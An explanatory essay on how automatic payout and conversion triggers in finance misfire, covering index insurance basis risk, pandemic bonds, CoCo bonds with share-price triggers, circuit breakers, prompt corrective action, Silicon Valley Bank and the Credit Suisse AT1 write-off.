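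Covid-19 did trigger a payout from the bonds, but late. For a coronavirus, the contract required a 12-week wait from the start of the outbreak, 250 deaths in poorer countries, at least 20 deaths in each of two countries, and continuing growth in cases. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020. The waiting period ended in late March, but according to an early calculation in April, the growth condition had still not been met. The calculation agent confirmed the trigger on 17 April, 108 days after China first reported the illness to the WHO.

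The Bank divided the payout of $195.84 million, the maximum for a coronavirus, among 64 of the world's poorest countries, an average of about $3 million each. It later dropped its plans for a second round of bonds.

The waiting period and the growth test reduced the chance of paying for an outbreak that would soon fade, which made the bonds easier to sell. But when every condition must hold before the bonds pay, an extra condition can prevent false payouts but can only add to missed or late ones. Suppose four independent conditions each hold in 90% of the outbreaks that deserve a payout. All four would hold together in only about 66% of them.

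### Measuring the error among Kenyan herders

Researchers can learn little about the usual gap between payouts and losses from well-known failures like Malawi and the pandemic bonds. To estimate that gap, they need payout and loss data from many policyholders, including those for whom the insurance worked.

Index-based livestock insurance began in Marsabit, a dry region of northern Kenya, in 2010. Satellites measure how green the vegetation is, and a formula fitted to past data uses the readings to predict the share of animals that will die in each area. The policy pays only for predicted deaths above 15%. If the prediction is 35%, a family that has insured ten cattle worth $400 each receives 20% of their value, or $800, whether it lost six animals or one. If the prediction is 12%, a family that lost half its herd gets nothing.

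Jensen, Barrett and Mude (2016), in *Index Insurance Quality and Basis Risk*, used repeated surveys of 924 households over four years to compare each household's livestock losses with what the index insurance would have paid. They then divided the risk of large losses into a part shared by households in the same area and a part specific to each household, such as disease or theft.

Full insurance removed about 63% of the shared risk, a respectable result for a satellite reading, but the household-specific risk was so large that policyholders were left with about 69% of their total risk from large losses. Better satellites or a better formula could reduce the error in the shared part, but could hardly help a family whose animals die while the neighbours' survive. This limit applies to any index that covers an area, and it was severe even in a region where people had assumed that drought hit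 everyone together.

Clarke, Mahul, Rao and Verma (2012), in *Weather Based Crop Insurance in India*, compared 270 weather-index products with past crop yields. They estimated that when a crop failed completely, there was about a one-in-three chance that the insurance would pay nothing.

Index insurance can still help families even if it misses some losses. Janzen and Carter's *After the Drought* (2019) examines Marsabit households around the payout that followed the 2011 drought. Insured families with larger herds were less likely to sell animals to get through the crisis, and poorer insured families were less likely to cut back on meals. Because the index paid that season, these results do not show how families fare when they have paid for cover, lose their animals and receive nothing.

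### Why a cautious person might refuse

That last outcome is central to *A Theory of Rational Demand for Index Insurance* (2016) by the economist Daniel Clarke. Few farmers buy index insurance at market prices. Clarke showed that a well-informed person might refuse it because she is very averse to risk, so low demand doesn't necessarily come from confusion or distrust.

Suppose a farmer has wealth of 100 and may lose 50 in a drought. She can pay a premium of 5 for a policy that pays out 50 if the index crosses its threshold.

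| | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| No drought loss, no payout | 100 | 95 |
| Loss and payout | 50 | 95 |
| Loss, no payout (missed trigger) | 50 | 45 |
| No loss, payout (false trigger) | 100 | 145 |

Without insurance, the farmer's worst outcome is 50. With insurance it is 45, because a missed trigger leaves her without the crop or the premium. Someone who cares only about the worst case should therefore refuse the policy, however small the chance of a missed trigger. They would buy ordinary insurance that always paid when the crop failed, because it would leave the farmer with 95 whatever happened.

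Most people also care about the other outcomes. Suppose a loss occurs 10% of the time, and the index pays in 10% of seasons and pays out for 60% of losses. The premium of 5 then equals the average payout. The chance of ending up with 50 or less falls from 10% to 4%, but the outcome in those 4% of cases is slightly worse than before.

If the insurer charges 6 to cover its costs, a farmer who is indifferent to risk refuses the policy, because her average wealth would fall from 95 to 94. For other farmers, the choice depends on how much more an extra unit of wealth is worth to them when they are poor. Economists often assume that halving someone's wealth multiplies the value of an extra unit by 2 to the power of *r*, where *r* measures aversion to risk. Farmers with an *r* of 2 or 5 buy the policy, but those with an *r* of 1 or 10 refuse it. For a farmer with an *r* of 10, an extra unit is worth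 about a thousand times as much when her wealth is halved, so the small extra loss after a missed trigger outweighs everything else.

Demand therefore rises with risk aversion up to a point, then falls. This is a problem for anyone who sells index insurance as protection for the most vulnerable, since people close to destitution have the most to fear from that extra loss. The result does not prove that missed triggers explain low sales in any particular place. Farmers may also lack cash when the premium is due, or doubt that the insurer will pay. The model also assumes that farmers know the odds, but few buyers do. The effect would be weaker if farmers had savings or credit to fall back on after a missed trigger, or a second chance to claim under a hybrid trigger.

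Even governments may need help judging how likely a payout is to miss the real loss. In *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*, the actuary Xuan You argues that actuaries should run a proposed trigger through a range of plausible events and show buyers where the payout and the loss would differ. She expects more inexperienced buyers if Bermuda, where much of this market is based, adopts a January 2026 proposal to let companies and governments buy parametric cover more directly.

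### Ordinary insurance also falls short

Defenders of index insurance reply that critics compare it with an ideal policy that nobody sells. The opinion piece in Insurance Journal points out that traditional policies have deductibles, payment limits and exclusions, and that insurers sometimes handle claims badly. A homeowner whose policy excludes floods can pay premiums for years and get nothing after a flood. With the numbers from the farmer's example, the homeowner would also end up with 45.

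Economic theory supports the comparison. Doherty and Schlesinger (1990), in *Rational Insurance Purchasing*, studied ordinary policies that might fail to pay a valid claim, for example because the insurer goes bankrupt. They found that more risk-averse people do not necessarily buy more of this insurance, for much the same reason as in Clarke's model.

But these shortfalls differ. A deductible of 10 would leave the farmer with 85 after a loss, which is far better than 50, and she would know about it when she bought the policy. A wrongly refused claim is closer to a missed trigger, but she could complain to a regulator or go to court, where evidence of her loss would count. Under an index policy, that evidence is irrelevant if the reading is correct. The reply would be stronger if the article gave figures for how often ordinary policies leave large losses unpaid. An ordinary insurer would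 have to reject a great many valid claims to do as badly as the index policies in the Indian estimate, which miss a third of total crop failures.

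## What goes wrong when the trigger is a market price?

When the trigger is a share price, the response can change the price, because investors value a share partly by guessing whether the trigger will fire. By contrast, a payout from a catastrophe bond cannot change the air pressure of the storm that set it off. Economists ran into the problem with share prices after the 2008 financial crisis, when many of them wanted banks to issue bonds that would turn into shares if the bank's share price fell far enough. For some values of the bank's assets, two different share prices were consistent with such a contract, and for others no price was.

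### Why use the share price?

A contingent convertible bond, or CoCo, is bank debt that turns into shares or loses some or all of its value when a trigger is met. The economist Mark Flannery proposed the version with a share-price trigger in 2005. A bank in trouble needs more capital just when investors are least willing to supply it, partly because much of any new money would protect existing creditors. A CoCo arranges for that capital in advance. *Contingent Capital* (Prescott, 2011) points out that conversion brings in little cash, but it cancels debt, so the bank can lose more before it fails. If conversion would give bondholders many new shares, existing shareholders have a reason to avoid big risks beforehand, because their stake would shrink.

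Somebody or something has to decide when the bonds convert. The bank's managers might hold out for a recovery or a bailout, and regulators might delay, as they did with the thrifts. Capital ratios come from accounts that lag behind events, whereas a share price is public, changes all day and reflects what investors expect to happen next. Economists also had evidence that prices can combine scattered information well. Prescott cites a 1984 finding that orange juice futures prices predicted variations in Florida's weather better than the National Weather Service did.

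The price of the bank's senior bonds would be a worse trigger than its share price. Sundaresan and Wang (2010) explain in *On the Design of Contingent Capital with Market Trigger* that CoCo holders take losses before senior bondholders. The senior bonds therefore barely fall in price while the CoCos still protect them, and by the time they do fall, conversion is probably too late to save the bank. Shareholders lose money first, so the share price gives the earliest warning.

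But banks did not adopt the idea. All CoCos issued by 2018 used triggers based on capital in the bank's accounts, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Using Economic Experiments to Improve Contingent Convertible Capital Bonds* (2018). Balter, Schweizer and Vera report in *Contingent Capital with Stock Price Triggers in Interbank Networks* (2020) that Flannery blamed this mainly on the worry about circular prices.

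### Two prices or none

Suppose a bank has 1 billion shares, $90 billion of senior debt and $5 billion of CoCos, which convert if the share price is $6 or less. All the debt is due today, and everyone knows what the assets are worth. The shareholders own whatever is left after the bank pays its debts.

Suppose a bank has assets of $102 billion and its CoCos convert into 1.5 billion new shares if the share price is below $6. If investors expect no conversion, they subtract both the senior debt and the CoCos from the assets, which leaves $7 billion for 1 billion shares, or $7 each. The price is above the trigger, so the bonds do not convert, as investors expected. If investors expect conversion, they subtract only the senior debt and divide the remaining $12 billion among 2.5 billion shares, which gives $4.80 each. The bonds then convert, again as expected. The bank's condition is the same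 in both cases, and the contract does not determine which price the market will settle on.

Now suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion and CoCos that convert into only 0.2 billion new shares. Without conversion, a share is worth $5, which is low enough to require conversion. But conversion would leave $10 billion for 1.2 billion shares, or $8.33 each, which is too high to allow it. Whichever outcome investors expect, they will set a share price that leads to the other.

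| | 1.5 billion new shares, assets of $102 billion | 0.2 billion new shares, assets of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Price if investors expect no conversion | $7.00 (no conversion) | $5.00 (conversion) |
| Price if investors expect conversion | $4.80 (conversion) | $8.33 (no conversion) |
| Consistent prices | Two | None |

Economists call a price that fits with everyone's expectations an equilibrium, so the first bank has multiple equilibria and the second has none. Both results hold across a range of asset values. With 1.5 billion new shares, there are two equilibrium prices whenever assets are above $101 billion and at most $105 billion. With 0.2 billion new shares, there is no equilibrium price when assets are above $97.2 billion and at most $101 billion.

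Nobody proposed CoCos that would reward shareholders, as the second bank's do, but many real ones can. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland cites a sample in which 55% of CoCo issues wrote off some or all of the debt upon conversion, which can easily leave the old shareholders better off. Prescott adds that when a bank is close to insolvency, cancelling debt can raise the share price even if the conversion creates many new shares.

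Both problems arise because conversion transfers value between CoCo holders and the old shareholders. At the first bank, CoCo holders swap a $5 billion claim for shares worth $7.2 billion, at the old shareholders' expense. At the second, they swap it for shares worth about $1.7 billion, and the old shareholders gain. Sundaresan and Wang concluded that the share price can be unique only if conversion transfers no value when the price is exactly at the trigger. In this example, the new shares must be worth $5 billion at $6 each, so the bank must issue about 833 million of them. The bonds then convert if assets are $101 billion or less and otherwise do not.

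That is easy to arrange for a single day when all debts are due, but much harder for a bond with years to run. Before a CoCo matures, its value usually differs from its face value because it may never be repaid in full. Sundaresan and Wang give the example of a $10 billion CoCo with a trigger price of $5, for which 2 billion new shares are the right number at maturity. One period earlier, the risk of loss has reduced the bond's value to $5.83 billion, so the right number is about 1.17 billion. If 2 billion shares were issued at conversion then, the share price could be either $6.67 or $4.17. A contract would have to adjust the number of shares at every moment to match the CoCo's value, which itself depends on the contract.

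If conversion transfers no value at the trigger price, it also does not punish the owners of a bank that took too much risk, so CoCos lose one of their attractions.

When two prices are possible, investors have a reason to push for the one they prefer. CoCo holders in the first bank would gain $2.2 billion from conversion. They could borrow shares and sell them to drive the price down to $6, then replace the borrowed shares with the new ones they receive. Shareholders would have a reason to buy shares to keep the price up. Sundaresan and Wang point to a similar fight in 1994 and 1995 over options that paid out if the price of certain Venezuelan government bonds rose to a set level. The fund that owned the options bought the bonds to raise their price, while the investment bank that had sold the options tried to keep it down. At the height of the fight, about a fifth of the bonds changed hands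 and the price rose by 10%.

### Does the problem survive in a real market?

In the example, investors set the price only once. *Market-Triggered Changes in Capital Structure* (Glasserman and Nouri, 2016) shows that multiple equilibria largely disappear if trading is continuous, because the price adjusts before it reaches the trigger.

The bank with 1.5 billion new shares shows why. Suppose its debts are due later, its asset value moves without sudden jumps and its senior debt is safe. Investors might expect the CoCos to survive until assets fall to $101 billion. A share would then be worth $4.40 just after conversion, so nobody would pay much more than that just before. But the price would have to pass the $6 trigger on its way down to $4.40, so the bonds would convert earlier than investors had expected. The same reasoning rules out every conversion point below $105 billion. At $105 billion,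 a share is worth $6 after conversion, so the price can fall smoothly to the trigger and stay there as the bonds convert.

This argument works only if conversion hurts shareholders, which is Glasserman and Nouri's main condition for an equilibrium to exist. It doesn't apply to the bank with 0.2 billion new shares, because conversion there would push the price back up.

Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019), in *On Equilibrium When Contingent Capital Has a Market Trigger*, independently reached a similar result and found an error in the proof of Sundaresan and Wang's main theorem. The theorem required the no-transfer condition to hold at conversion and at all times before it, but they show that it needs to hold only at conversion. Before then, the CoCo can be worth less than the shares its holders would receive, so a contract can penalise shareholders and still have a single price. The correction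 makes possible much of what supporters of share-price triggers wanted.

But trading may not be continuous when it matters most. A bank's assets can lose value overnight while the exchange is closed, and exchanges sometimes suspend trading in a crisis. Berg and Schliephake (2024), in *Market-Triggered Contingent Capital with Incomplete Information*, note that multiple equilibria return in Glasserman and Nouri's own analysis when trading is intermittent. Their solution is instead to drop the assumption that every investor knows exactly what the bank's assets are worth.

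In their model, each trader receives a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of the bank's asset value. In the earlier example of the bank with 1.5 billion new shares, a trader whose estimate is a little above $101 billion knows that many others probably have estimates below $101 billion and will expect conversion. She therefore expects it too and sells. A trader with a slightly higher estimate can anticipate her reasoning and does the same, and the process repeats at higher estimates. Traders with estimates near $105 billion reason downwards in the same way, but expect no conversion. The two chains of reasoning meet at one asset value, below which the bonds always convert and above which they never do.

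However, the bonds convert at a higher asset value than the trigger alone would imply, because traders sell partly for fear that others will. Conversion also becomes more likely as the number of new shares rises, so a contract that heavily dilutes shareholders will sometimes convert the debt of a fairly healthy bank. The result holds only if traders' private estimates are accurate compared with any public information and enough random trading keeps the market price from revealing everything. Otherwise traders can again coordinate on either outcome. A market in a panic may not meet these conditions.

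Prescott considers several ways to repair the contract. The number of new shares could rise gradually as the price falls, so that the price never jumps. An exchange could ban trades at prices in the ambiguous range, but a regulator would need a great deal of information to set that range. Conversion could also be tied to the combined market value of the bank's shares and debt, which is $102 billion for the first bank whether or not the CoCos convert. But bank debt trades much less than shares do, and if conversion makes the bank healthier, as supporters of CoCos hope, the combined value will jump too.

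One bank's conversion can also affect other banks, because banks hold each other's CoCos. Balter and colleagues cite estimates that other banks hold between 5% and 50% of European CoCos, depending on the data. In their model, whether prices exist and are unique depends on the contract terms, not on who holds the bonds. But a conversion can weaken a bank that holds the converted CoCos and set off another conversion, or strengthen that bank and prevent one. In some cases exactly one bank has to convert to save all the others, and the model does not determine which.

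### When an official reads the price

Like an automatic trigger, a supervisor who uses her judgement can misread the share price, because traders try to predict her decision and their predictions change the price. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) gives the example of a company's board that must decide whether to dismiss the chief executive. A middling share price could mean that he is mediocre and will stay, or that he is terrible and investors expect the board to replace him.

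*An Experimental Analysis of Contingent Capital with Market-Price Triggers* (Davis, Korenok and Prescott, 2013) gives a numerical example. Suppose intervention would add $2 to the value of a bank's shares, and the supervisor wants to intervene only if the shares would be worth less than $5 without it. A weak bank's shares are worth $3.50 without intervention, so traders who expect her to intervene will pay $5.50. A healthy bank's shares are worth $5.50 without intervention. The supervisor therefore can't tell from a price of $5.50 whether the bank is weak or healthy.

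Nor can traders settle on a price that would let her tell whether a bank is healthy or weak. If she always intervenes at $5.50, the healthy bank's shares are worth $7.50, so they will not trade at $5.50. If she never intervenes at that price, the weak bank's shares are worth only $3.50, so they will not trade at $5.50 either. And if each bank had its own price, she would know which one to help, and the expected help would bring the weak bank's price back up to $5.50. In this model, the price was a good guide to the bank's health until the supervisor relied on it, which is close to what Goodhart had in mind.

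The ambiguity arises only when intervention raises the share price. If the supervisor's intervention lowers it, for example by forcing the bank to sell assets cheaply, weaker banks always have lower share prices than stronger ones, so she can work out the bank's condition from the price.

She can also do so if her own information is good enough. In the example, the two banks that trade at $5.50 differ by $2 in underlying value. If her own examination is always accurate to within less than $1, it will rule out one of them. Bond and colleagues prove that this holds generally when her error is always less than half the effect of the intervention. If her information is only just good enough, there may be other equilibria in which she intervenes too often. If it is much worse, no equilibrium exists. They interpret this as a breakdown of trading, because dealers would lose money at any price they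 quoted.

In this model, a supervisor who knows little about a bank learns least from its share price, even though traders know everything about the bank. This undermines the hope that market prices could replace bank examinations. *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2015) adds that a government may sometimes do better by committing to rely less on market prices, because heavy reliance can reduce the information they contain.

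### Student traders and student regulators

No bank had issued CoCos with a share-price trigger, so Davis and colleagues tested the theory in a laboratory. They recruited 424 undergraduates at Virginia Commonwealth University in 2010 and 2011. In each session, ten students traded an asset in a series of 110-second periods. The asset's underlying value varied between $2 and $8 in laboratory currency from period to period. Six traders would receive the full value of each unit they held at the end, while the other four would receive 60 cents less per unit, which gave those four a reason to sell. Traders knew their own value but not which group they were in.

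With no trigger, the market worked well. Prices were about 20 cents below the full value, and about 95% of the units ended up with the traders who valued them most.

The experimenters then added a rule that changed the asset's value by $2 if the median price in a period was below $5. In some rounds this "conversion" added $2, as when a bank writes off debt, and in others it subtracted $2, as when a bank creates many new shares. Conversion was supposed to happen only when the underlying value was below $5. In other sessions, three more students acted as regulators. They saw the median price but not the underlying value, and earned money for converting when they should. One randomly chosen regulator's decision took effect.

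Both methods often failed near the threshold. The table gives the share of wrong decisions.

| Effect of conversion | Underlying value | Fixed trigger | Student regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds $2 | $4.40 to $4.99 | 58% | 34% |
| Adds $2 | $5.00 to $5.59 | Few | 50% |
| Subtracts $2 | $5.00 to $5.59 | 67% | 45% |

When conversion added value, traders knew that an asset worth $4.80 would be worth $6.80 after conversion. If they bid accordingly, the price rose above the $5 trigger and prevented the conversion they were paying for. When conversion subtracted value, traders' fear of losing $2 pushed the price below the trigger even for assets worth slightly more than $5, and two thirds of the time this caused a conversion that should not have occurred.

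The fixed trigger looks better over a broader range. *Experimenting with Contingent Capital Triggers* (Prescott and Price, 2012), a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, reports an error rate of 38% for values from $3 to $5 when conversion added value, and 33% for values from $5 to $7 when it subtracted value. Both methods did well far from the threshold. Errors close to it may also do the least harm, since it matters less whether a borderline bank converts.

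The regulators' results only partly fit the theory. Their mistakes were more widely spread when conversion added value, as Bond and colleagues' model would suggest. But the model also implies that regulators should have made no mistakes when conversion subtracted value, because they could have inferred the underlying value from the price. Instead, many apparently just converted whenever the price was below about $5, much as the fixed trigger did.

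In another set of sessions, traders could also buy and sell a ticket that paid $1 if the regulator converted. In theory, this removes the ambiguity. If the asset trades at $6 and the ticket at 95 cents, traders are almost sure that the regulator will convert, which adds $2, so the underlying value must be about $4. If the ticket trades at 5 cents, the value must be about $6. The tickets made prices somewhat more accurate, but they barely reduced the overall number of wrong decisions.

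The experimenters ran a second study with 234 students in 2014 and 2015 to see whether regulators could do better than a fixed trigger. Davis and Prescott (2017) found that regulators made fewer errors when conversion reduced the value of the shares, but more when conversion increased it. For the heavily dilutive CoCos that most proposals favour, this is an argument for letting regulators decide when to convert.

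Extra information did not always help. In some sessions each regulator had a 50% chance of learning the true value, and traders did not know whether the regulator had learned it. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, traders tended to behave as if the regulators always knew. Prices then reflected decisions that only an informed regulator could make, and errors were frequent. When regulators could pay to wait for better information, they waited too often because they feared converting by mistake. The regulators were students with only a few dollars at stake, but they still showed some of the reluctance to act that a trigger is supposed to overcome.

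These were small markets, and participants in the first study earned an average of $23.25. There were no CoCos to trade, so nobody could try to force a conversion to benefit bondholders. The rule also used the price only once, at the end of each period. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the continuous markets in Glasserman and Nouri's reply, but they suggest that people handle the simpler, one-shot problem badly.

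### China's circuit breaker

Stock exchanges have more experience with a different price trigger, the circuit breaker, which stops trading after a large fall or rise. The pause is meant to give investors time to think. But investors who need to sell may fear being locked in and sell earlier, as the price approaches the limit. If enough of them do this, their selling causes the halt. Economists call this a magnet effect.

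China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, moved 5% from the previous day's close, trading stopped for 15 minutes. A 7% move closed the market for the rest of the day. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell past both limits. It did so again on 7 January, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

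The timing suggests a magnet effect. On both days, the index's loss grew from 5% to 7% within minutes of the restart, although the pause was supposed to calm investors. The limits were so close together that anyone who still held shares after the first halt had good reason to expect a second. China's securities regulator partly agreed, saying that the breaker was not the main cause of the fall but that some investors had rushed to sell ahead of it.

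Investors had other reasons to sell that week. The currency was weakening, a survey of manufacturers had been poor, and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire. The index fell by about 5% again on 11 January, when no circuit breaker was in force. A magnet effect is also hard to identify from the speed of a fall, because prices mostly reach a limit on days when they are already falling fast. Two days of trading cannot show how far the index would have dropped without the rule. The laboratory markets offer some evidence that a threshold can pull prices towards it, but there the trigger changed the asset's value, while a halt only delays its sale.

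A trading halt would be a particular problem for a bank with CoCos that convert when its share price falls to a set level. If its shares stop trading at $7 and reopen after bad news, the price can't fall gradually to $6, and investors again have to guess whether others expect conversion.

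## Why did bank triggers based on capital ratios and credit ratings misfire?

Most triggers for banks use capital ratios, which are calculated from a bank's accounts, or credit ratings. Both are less volatile than share prices. These triggers misfired for three reasons. Capital ratios fell too late because losses take time to reach the accounts. Banks could also influence their own ratios. And when downgrades by rating agencies set off triggers at the insurer AIG in 2008, the company really was in trouble, but the response made the trouble worse.

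### Why a capital ratio lags

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if the bank sold its assets at the values in its accounts and paid its debts. A capital ratio divides this by the bank's assets, usually after weighting them for risk, so that a company loan may count in full and a government bond not at all. The most closely watched version is the common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which counts almost nothing as capital except money from shareholders and profits the bank has kept.

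Suppose a bank has $100 million of loans, all counted in full when calculating its capital ratio, and owes depositors $90 million, so it has $10 million of capital and a capital ratio of 10%. Then property prices collapse, and borrowers will eventually fail to repay $12 million. The bank is already insolvent, but most of these borrowers are still paying, so the ratio stays at 10%. If the bank records $2 million of losses in the first quarter, the ratio falls only to 8.2%. The bank would have to record more than $8 million of losses before its capital fell to 2% of assets, the point at which American regulators must usually close a bank.

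Accounting rules cause part of the delay. Until the early 2020s, American banks generally recorded a loss on a loan only once it had probably already occurred, even if they expected more losses. Bank managers also affect the timing. They estimate how much borrowers will repay, and they can give a struggling borrower more time, which delays classifying the loan as bad.

### Prompt corrective action

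Congress introduced prompt corrective action in 1991, after regulators had let insolvent thrifts stay open. GAO's *Bank Supervision*, testimony that year from Congress's audit agency, had found that regulators focused on a bank's capital and neglected the problems depleting it. GAO wanted "tripwires" tied to specific unsafe practices. The law told regulators to set standards for matters such as management and loan quality, but it tied the firmest responses to capital.

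The thresholds below applied during the 2008 financial crisis. Banks also had to meet other ratios, and failing any one could move a bank into a lower category.

| Category | Main threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | Capital of at least 10% of risk-weighted assets | None |
| Adequately capitalised | At least 8% | Limits on some unstable deposits |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank must produce a plan to restore its capital |
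| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Stricter measures, which can include dismissing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) examined how the rule worked between January 2006 and September 2010, when 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories. By the end of the period, 270 of them had failed, 223 were still in trouble, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund, and only 30 had recovered. Another 25 banks failed without setting off the trigger.

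The trigger fired at 92% of the banks that failed, and few of the banks that set it off were healthy, but it fired late. Nearly half of the 270 banks failed within two quarters of becoming undercapitalised, and every one of them cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, only slightly below the 29.1% at banks that failed without setting off the trigger.

If the accounts are right, closing a bank with equity worth 2% of its assets should cost the fund very little. Selling a failed bank's assets in a hurry adds to the loss, but a gap of more than a quarter of all assets suggests that many banks' accounts were far too optimistic.

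After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower at banks that had gone through prompt corrective action, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison covers only banks that failed, so it leaves out any that the rule saved. FDIC officials told GAO that banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. They also said that the 90-day deadline gives buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which leads to higher bids. Both claims are plausible, but they come from officials who use the rule.

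Other measures gave earlier warning. At the end of 2007, bad loans and repossessed property made up 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed, compared with 1.0% at similar banks that survived. GAO reviewed 252 failed banks and found that regulators had put 82.5% of them on a watch list in the two years before failure. The median time from listing to failure was 631 days.

The law allowed regulators to use that time to act before capital ran low, but in many cases they took no enforcement action, or took it only in the last days before the bank failed or set off the trigger. This supports the argument that officials with discretion put off costly action. However, the trigger could force them to act only once it fired, and it had not fired for most of those 631 days. Federal Reserve OIG (2011), a review by the Fed's inspector general, likewise concluded that regulators had applied prompt corrective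 action properly, and that its reliance on capital and the suddenness of the downturn had limited its effect.

GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on other measures, and the regulators generally agreed.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) met its capital requirements until it failed in March 2023. At the end of 2022 its parent company had a CET1 ratio of 12%, compared with an average of 10% at other large banks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. A bank needed 6.5% to count as well capitalised on that measure.

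SVB's customers were mostly technology start-ups and their investors, who deposited huge sums during the boom of 2020 and 2021. The bank put much of this money into long-term, government-backed bonds and mortgage securities. These carried little default risk, but they paid a fixed return, so their market price fell when interest rates rose in 2022 and investors could get a better return elsewhere.

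Most of that fall did not reduce SVB's capital ratio. A bank that intends and is able to keep a security until it is repaid may classify it as "held to maturity" and record it at roughly what it cost. SVB had classified 78% of its securities this way, nearly twice the share at its peers. It had to disclose the fall in their market value but did not have to deduct it from capital. By the end of 2022 this unrealised loss was about $15.2 billion. The bank's capital was $15.5 billion, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Deducting the loss would have left roughly $0.3 billion, before any tax relief.

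The accounting rule is reasonable for a bank that can hold a safe bond to maturity, because the bank gets its money back and a temporary fall in price need not matter. SVB could hold its bonds only as long as its depositors stayed, and about 94% of its deposits were uninsured, which gave customers a strong reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. SVB also could not easily sell a few securities at a time to raise cash, because selling some would generally have forced it to revalue the whole held-to-maturity portfolio.

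On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of its other securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. Customers took this as a sign of distress, and the next day they asked to withdraw about $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits. Requests for another $100 billion followed on 10 March, and California's banking regulator closed the bank that morning. The FDIC later estimated the loss to the insurance fund at $16.1 billion. No ratio based on quarterly accounts could have tracked a two-day run, but the loss behind the run had built up over a year.

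Subtracting only some unrealised losses from the capital ratio would have made little difference. The Congressional Research Service (2023) recalculated the CET1 ratios of SVB and comparable banks after subtracting unrealised losses on securities classified as "available for sale". SVB still did not look weak beside the others, because 85% of its losses were on securities classified as "held to maturity". A rule that counts losses only on available-for-sale securities also gives banks a reason to classify securities as held to maturity.

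Other observers did not do much better. The Federal Reserve notes that the bank's credit ratings had been stable since 2015, and that only one of 24 share analysts recommended selling on 1 March. The bank's supervisors had found weaknesses but did not downgrade their own rating until August 2022. Investors gave a partial warning, as the share price had fallen far from its November 2021 peak and more traders bet against the bank from April 2022. But the price was fairly steady in the period before the announcement, so a trigger based on it would have had to fire during the long decline, when shares in other technology-related companies were also falling.

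### When weak banks report strong ratios

SVB's choice of category was legal and mostly public. Banks can also raise their capital ratios less visibly, by changing the risk weights on their assets. Large banks are allowed to estimate some of these weights with their own models. Suppose a bank has $6 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 6%. If a revised model lowers the risk-weighted assets to $80 billion, the ratio rises to 7.5%, although the bank has the same loans and the same capital. A CoCo bond that converts when the ratio falls below 7%, a typical trigger, would have converted before the revision but not after it.

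In a comparison published in 2011, Andrew Haldane, then an official at the Bank of England, divided large banks into "crisis banks", which failed or needed public help after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, and others that needed none. The two groups' average regulatory capital ratios were almost the same before the bankruptcy. Shortly before it, the crisis banks' average even rose above that of the others. *A Reexamination of Contingent Convertibles with Stock Price Triggers* (Pennacchi and Tchistyi, 2015) uses this comparison to argue for market triggers.

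Haldane also calculated a ratio from the market value of each bank's shares. The crisis banks' average ratio fell substantially well before Lehman failed and ended far below the other group's average, which was steadier.

Lag alone could explain why the accounting ratios did not fall, but it does not explain well why the weaker group's ratio rose. Pennacchi and Tchistyi cite three studies from 2014 and 2015 that found that distressed banks push their reported ratios up. Some of the rise may also have been real, since a bank under pressure has good reason to raise money or sell risky assets. Goodhart's law describes this kind of reaction. Regulators rely on the ratio most when banks are in their worst condition, but that is also when banks most need a high ratio, so it becomes least informative then.

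Haldane's comparison is weaker evidence for a particular market trigger. It compares group averages once it is known which banks got into trouble. To set a threshold, a regulator would also need to know how often a healthy bank's market ratio falls as far as a troubled bank's, for instance in a general panic. The market values Haldane observed also set off no conversions, and tying a response to them could change how they move, as the work on CoCos with share-price triggers found.

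### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse's additional tier 1 (AT1) bonds, a type of CoCo, had two triggers, one numerical and one that depended on a judgement. Under the numerical trigger, the bank would write off the bonds if its CET1 ratio fell below a set level of at most 7%. Clients had been withdrawing money from the Swiss bank for months when the authorities arranged its takeover by its rival UBS on 19 March 2023. The numerical trigger did not fire, because the ratio had been 14.1% at the end of 2022, about twice the highest trigger level.

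Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, still ordered the bank to write off all of its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. Shareholders, who normally lose their money before bondholders do, received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs.

FINMA relied partly on a separate clause in the contract that allowed a write-off after a "viability event". This broadly meant that the regulator considered a write-off essential to save the bank, or that the bank needed public support that would improve its capital. FINMA also relied on an emergency ordinance that the Swiss government had amended the same day.

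About 3,000 investors appealed, in roughly 360 cases. On 1 October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled in one of them that the write-off had been unlawful (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The judges held that no viability event had occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the support from the government and the central bank had supplied cash without directly adding to its capital. They also found that FINMA's order lacked an adequate legal basis, and considered the emergency provision unconstitutional. They revoked the order but did not yet decide whether to reverse the write-off.

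FINMA (2025) announced that it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and UBS also appealed, according to the Swiss public broadcaster SRF (*US-Berufungsgericht lehnt AT1-Klage gegen die Schweiz ab*). The lower court, the Federal Administrative Court, has suspended the other cases until the Supreme Court decides (*Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025). The appeal was still pending in late October 2026, when the business magazine Bilanz discussed its prospects (*Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni*, 2026).

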